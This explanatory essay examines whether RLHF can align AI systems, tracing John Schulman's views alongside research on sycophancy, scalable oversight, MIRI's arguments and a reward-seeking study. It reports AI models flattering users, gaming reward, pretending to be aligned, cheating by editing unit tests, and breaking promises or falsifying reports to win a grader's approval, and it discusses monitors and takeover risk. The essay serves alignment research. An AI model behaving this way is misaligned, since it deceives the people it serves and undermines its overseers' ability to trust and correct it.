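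An update that OpenAI made to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025 fits the idea. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the people who wrote the prompts were also judging the answers. OpenAI believed that the combined changes in the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably added to the problem.

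This doesn't isolate Schulman's cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A thumbs-up differs from a labeler's choice in other ways too, because the user rates a single answer without instructions or an alternative to compare it with. Lambert suspects that a reward model trained on these ratings was too easy to over-optimize, because reinforcement learning increases whichever of several rewards is easiest to increase. If he is right, different judges might not have helped much.

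The episode is stronger evidence for a warning that Casper and colleagues gave in 2023. If developers both train and evaluate a model by human approval, the evaluation will tend to miss whatever the training got wrong. Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small group of users, who liked it. Other human judges did notice a problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update anyway.

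A proper test of Schulman's idea would have the person who asked a question and a stranger judge the same answers, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Studies of existing preference data come closest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then measured how well each feature predicted people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat favored answers that matched the user's beliefs. The data came from Anthropic contractors who judged the model's replies in their own conversations, as in Schulman's hypothesis, but the analysis had no comparison group of outside judges.

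*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares data from such contractors with votes by real users and with choices by annotators in five countries. The study found that people's preference for validation depended on whether the user's claim was valid and what it was about. If human feedback taught sycophancy in the simplest way, people would prefer validation for all claims, even when the user is wrong. The datasets also differ in their instructions and questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who judges.

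Even so, it suggests how sycophancy could arise without bad judging. If most users' claims in the data are correct, labelers will rightly prefer answers that agree, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes what happens next. Let s be the share of answers that endorse a user's false belief before reinforcement learning, and let g be the average reward of those answers minus the average reward of the others. A small amount of optimization then changes s in proportion to

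s(1 − s) × g

With s at 20 percent and g at 0.5, this comes to 0.08, so sycophancy grows. It shrinks only if g is negative, which means the reward model scores correction above endorsement on average. In this case the problem is how the reward model generalizes. Replacing the judges wouldn't fix it, but adding comparisons in which the user is wrong might.

### Whose preferences count

Even perfect judges would disagree about what they want. Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. In the work they survey, labelers agreed with each other or with researchers between 63 and 77 percent of the time. Standard RLHF treats disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins. That majority depends on whom a company hires. About half of the labelers OpenAI described in 2022 were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Schulman told Patel that labelers working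 on technical subjects were more likely to be in India or other lower-income countries, while those working on English writing were more likely to be in the United States.

In their appendix, though, Casper and colleagues call this a limitation of AI alignment itself rather than of RLHF in particular. Any method that gives everyone the same model has to settle conflicts somehow. They point out that democracies also fail to satisfy everyone, but people tend to find them more acceptable than the alternatives.

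When Patel raised the problem of combining many people's preferences in 2024, Schulman said current methods might not be sufficient for higher-stakes uses. His answer was a written compromise, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It considers the user, the developer whose app they are using, OpenAI and the rest of humanity. Roughly, the model should follow the instructions of users and developers unless doing so harms other people. Casper's group also doubts that a reward function can represent even one person's values, which shift with context and time. Schulman was more optimistic, saying that preference models learn subtleties that would be hard to put in a manual. He guessed that a fairly long document could still capture most of them.

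Schulman later helped to test such documents as a co-author of *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The team used AI models to write over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to present to the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Andi Peng, who also worked on the Casper survey, is another co-author.

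The team collected answers from twelve models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five broke the Spec in 0.7 percent of the cases where their answers differed little and in 9.7 percent of the cases where they differed most. In some of these cases, the Spec's principles conflicted. Refusing a risky request could violate the instruction to assume good intentions, while granting it could violate a safety rule. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so the percentages don't describe everyday use.

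The three AI models that checked answers against the full Spec disagreed too, and any two of them agreed between 68 and 77 percent of the time. These rates are close to those of the human labelers in Casper's survey, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. One answer set out a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, and Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because the omissions made it inaccurate. Writing the rules down makes a disagreement easier to find and argue about, but someone still has to interpret the rules.

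Schulman's current company, Thinking Machines, would rather have many models than a single settlement. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, it objects that a handful of organizations train most of today's AI and then freeze it, and it calls for AIs "as diverse and distributed as people themselves are". The company released its Inkling model in July 2026, and Axios described the model in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) as a bet that businesses want AI they can customize.

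Customization partly answers the objection to a single reward function, because groups with different tastes no longer have to share one. It doesn't help when one user's request harms somebody else, which is why the Model Spec counts the rest of humanity as a stakeholder. It could also bring back the problem Schulman identified in 2025. If users adapt a model through their own feedback, the same person once again writes the prompt and judges the answer.

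## Can RLHF align systems more capable than their judges?

People could have caught most of the bad answers described so far. Expert testers noticed that something was off about GPT-4o, and anyone can look up when a footbridge opened. That safeguard disappears once an AI is better at a task than the people judging its work. Schulman has discussed this problem since 2021, and because his tone has varied, this section covers his statements in chronological order.

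### The warning of 2021

Schulman's Advocate in *Frequent arguments about alignment* expects smarter models to get better at gaming reward functions, for instance by "producing the convincing illusion of being insightful or helpful", and eventually to be capable of deceiving people intentionally. A policy can game a reward without any notion of fooling anyone, simply by learning that a certain kind of hollow answer scores well. To deceive deliberately, a model must also know the truth and choose its words to hide it from the judge.

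The post's Skeptic suggests waiting, since research on superhuman models will be speculative until such models exist. The Advocate replies that existing models already allow useful work, and that aligning superhuman AI "might require major conceptual advances". If those advances come too late, AI may already be so useful that people feel obliged to let it run companies. So in 2021 Schulman expected that RLHF would need to be supplemented, and his main candidate was AI help for the judges.

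### Helping the judge

The Advocate names debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling as proposals for assisted evaluation, all published in 2018. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a 10,000-line program, too long to read, has a security hole.

In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides. One points to a line of code that an attacker could exploit, and the other must defend that line or concede. The judge then has to assess only that line instead of the whole program. The method is based on a result from complexity theory, in which a judge with little computing power can settle far larger questions than it could alone by watching two perfect debaters. Real debaters are not perfect, and the method works only if a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

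In iterated amplification, a person splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether a given module checks its inputs, and copies of the current model answer them. A new model learns to give the combined answer in one step, and its copies answer the smaller questions in the next round. If each question is split into five, an answer depends on 125 small judgments after three levels, and errors can accumulate. If each judgment is right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and the answer is right only when all 125 judgments are, it will be right about 28 percent of the time.

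Recursive reward modeling is closest to ordinary RLHF. Developers first train assistants to help with parts of the evaluation, such as writing tests or explaining a module. People then use those assistants to compare whole programs, and developers train the reward model for the harder task on those comparisons.

The Advocate mentions one early attempt in this spirit, which retrieved evidence for human judges. WebGPT, which Schulman's team published six months later, put the idea into practice. The model had to collect quotations from web pages as it searched, and labelers saw these quotations when they judged its answers. They preferred its best answers to those of human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. A labeler can quickly check whether a quotation supports a claim, but not whether the model passed over better sources that contradict it. The WebGPT paper warned that a more capable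 model could pick sources that labelers would find convincing, and suggested debate as a remedy, since an opponent could find the sources the model left out.

### "Very safe", for a chatbot

Schulman sounded more relaxed in 2024, when he called RLHF "very safe" because the model only seeks approval. Patel had asked how OpenAI would notice a dangerous jump in ability while training models on long tasks. Schulman gave chat training as the reassuring case and distinguished it from long tasks with tools, which might reward strange intermediate steps. Even so, he expected a model on such a task to aim only for a very good final output.

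This claim is mostly about a different system, so it doesn't retract the 2021 warning. The Advocate was talking about future models that could deceive their judges, while Schulman was telling Patel about chatbots that, in his words, were hard to get to do anything coherent. But the reassurance depends on the assumption, absent from the 2021 post, that a model's goals can be inferred from what its training rewarded.

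Schulman doubted that current methods would suffice for high-stakes uses, but his concern was conflicts between stakeholders, not judges who can't follow the work. His plan for more capable systems still relied on much more than training. He wanted evaluations during training, both for misbehavior and for sudden jumps in ability. Before release he wanted simulated deployments that were more likely to go wrong than the real one, and afterwards a monitor, perhaps another AI, to watch for trouble. He preferred a series of small releases, each improving safety in step with capability. He thought that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived much sooner than expected, the few companies able to train the largest models should agree on limits, and perhaps pause. When Patel asked what they would be waiting for, Schulman replied, "I don't have a good answer to that." His plan would allow time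 for the conceptual advances he had called for in 2021, but it doesn't specify what they might be.

### Training for one goal and getting another

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reject the idea that a system's goals can be inferred from the reward it was trained on. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in the 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", and he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, presented it to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

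Their main example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans came to want things that went along with this in the ancestral environment, such as sweet food, rather than wanting to pass on their genes as such. Once they could, they invented sweeteners with no calories. On this view, training also selects only for behavior, so it can instill a goal other than the one rewarded, as Casper and colleagues also argue. The difference between the two goals shows only when circumstances change. A model rewarded for pleasing messages might end up caring about pleasing people, some feature of the messages, or something nobody has a name for.

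Yudkowsky also argues that learning the reward perfectly would be no better. Human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns exactly what they reward learns the errors too, and a capable enough model will do best by exploiting those errors or taking control of the raters. Developers can't count on correcting this as they go, because an output that fools the rater gets a good label, and a bad enough failure leaves nobody to retrain the model. Schulman's series of small releases works only if people notice such failures and survive them.

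However, Schulman doubts that a model asked to code an app would seek power, and he told Patel that AI doesn't necessarily have any intrinsic desire "unless we put it in the system". Yudkowsky and Soares would say that training produces desires nobody chose.

Schulman's app example works only if the model wants nothing beyond finishing the app, since seizing power would then be a poor use of its time. But a model trained on thousands of tasks may have picked up some broader goal, which a precise specification of the app would not limit. MIRI's argument is also incomplete. It shows that the reward doesn't determine the model's goal, but not that the goal will be large or long-term. A model rewarded one message at a time has little use for far-reaching plans. A commenter on Schulman's 2021 post similarly argued that language models seem quite intelligent without being very agentic, while the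 older arguments assumed that the two went together. Training on long tasks weakens both points, because it rewards planning.

### When the judge is the weaker model

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI until May 2024, gave a reason for doubting RLHF that doesn't assume models have hidden goals. In a talk that summer, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described experiments in which a small model stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then used it to label the other half, with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. If the large model learns only to imitate the small model, it will do no better than the small model. If it learns the task the labels were meant to teach, it should score close to what it would have scored with correct labels.

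On several standard language tasks, the large models clearly beat their teachers, even when they had used thousands of times more pre-training compute than the teachers had. On reward modeling, the task that matters for RLHF, they barely did. Leike took this as "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale". People would keep labeling as they do now, and models that could do much better would learn to be about as good as the labels. Leike acknowledged that this was reasoning by analogy and not a proof, since people aren't small models and in 2024 could usually still tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one.

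In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called Schulman's job of making current models behave important, but said it used techniques that Leike had made clear we should not expect to work on more capable systems. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Leike. This is a fair objection to relying on RLHF alone, but Schulman's Advocate had already asked for more than RLHF in 2021, and two of the remedies Leike later described are of the same kind as the Advocate's.

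One was a critic, a model that OpenAI trained to point out bugs in code. It missed far fewer of the bugs that people had planted, and Leike estimated very roughly that this improvement was equivalent to using 30 times the pre-training compute. But when people used the critic to decide whether a program was correct, they did only slightly better, and the difference could have been noise.

The other remedy did help people. OpenAI trained an "honest" model to solve school math problems correctly, a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that looked right, and a small verifier to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem got better and faster at judging the honest model's solutions. When the researchers rewarded a model for correct answers alone, people got worse at judging its solutions. But the honest model, trained to be readable, solved fewer problems than it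 could have. The math was also easy, and the researchers had the correct answers, which they won't have when models are more capable than their judges.

Leike disagrees with MIRI about deception. He argues that if spotting shady behavior is easier than producing it, a monitor that uses its full abilities should catch an agent of similar size. He presented this as a bold claim and invited the audience to disagree. The argument supports Schulman's monitoring plan better than Schulman's own case for it, provided that the monitor does use its full abilities.

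### What a grader's opinion is worth to a model

Some of what Schulman predicted in 2021 has happened. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that frontier models, in controlled tests, behaved in ways consistent with pretending to be aligned while pursuing something else. But neither his predictions nor these results establish what goals models acquire in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to measure one possibility, that models seek reward. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

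They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores it, will reward. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves exactly like a model that cares about the developers' wishes as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model in its prompt that the grader no longer does so doesn't work well, because capable models suspect a test and do what they think the real evaluator wants.

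So the researchers generated thousands of fake articles, memos and training manuals and fine-tuned two copies of the model on them to change its beliefs. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required a certain file-editing tool, but each copy had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

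They did this with two checkpoints (saved versions), one early and one late, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
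|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. Before reading any fake documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time, so the large change came from learning that the grader valued honesty. It then kept its word even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

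To check whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, the researchers used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Over four checkpoints, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the others, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

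They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. Learning to cheat raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weights model.

None of this tests RLHF. The fake documents describe an automatic code grader of the kind used with verifiable rewards, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding settings they tried. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of its grader in conversation, but they didn't measure that. They studied one training run, mostly on short tasks. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a commenter expected safety training to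 make models favor the developer over the grader, but noted that gpt-oss-120b, which had such training, still leaned toward the grader.

The result supports the distinction Schulman drew in 2024 between chat and tasks with tools, but it counts against his reason for calling chat training safe. A model whose only goal is approval for its output is very nearly what Højmark and colleagues mean by a reward-seeker, and theirs broke explicit promises when it expected that doing so would win approval. It did so on the kind of well-specified coding task Schulman had used as his example, though it did not try to take over anything.

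The evidence for MIRI's case is mixed. The late checkpoint had learned something other than what its developers intended, and ordinary testing would not have shown it. But it had learned, at least in part, to follow the grader, which fits Yudkowsky's argument about exploiting raters better than the argument that reward doesn't determine which goal a model learns. The method also can't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and MIRI's fears depend heavily on which it is.

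The finding is a problem for Schulman's reliance on testing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the researchers, points out that a reward-seeker may score highly on alignment tests because those have graders too. Training it not to misbehave may only teach it what graders check. The researchers' own test works because the model believes the fake documents, and in the LessWrong discussion one of them doubted that more capable models would keep believing such documents.

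### Checking the checkers

Schulman addressed the same weak point in a December 2025 interview with Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. He discussed training generators and verifiers together, along with training through games between several models, according to daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*. The generator produces answers while the verifier learns to judge them, so the verifier can improve as the answers do. A fixed reward model can't improve this way, which is why policies eventually exceed its ability to judge them. OpenAI's math experiment, a small example of the method, also shows that the two models need an outside check on which answers are right. Without one, they may come to share the same mistakes.

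Paul Christiano worked on RLHF, debate and amplification. According to Patel's summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

In September 2026, Patel asked Schulman for the most likely technical reason why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. One possibility Schulman gave was that "the models can't check themselves well enough". He was explaining why progress in capabilities might stall, not discussing alignment, but the same weakness would limit any plan in which models check other models, including his own proposals since 2021.

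According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), Schulman said that training on tasks with checkable answers has also improved models on tasks that are harder to check. He added that nobody had any prior reason to expect this. If this pattern continues, judges may need to check less than Leike feared. Schulman also called specifying the right goal the first part of alignment, and thought it would be the last job left to people even if AI did all the technical work. He expected AI to surpass the best human experts at everything that can be done on a computer within three to four years.
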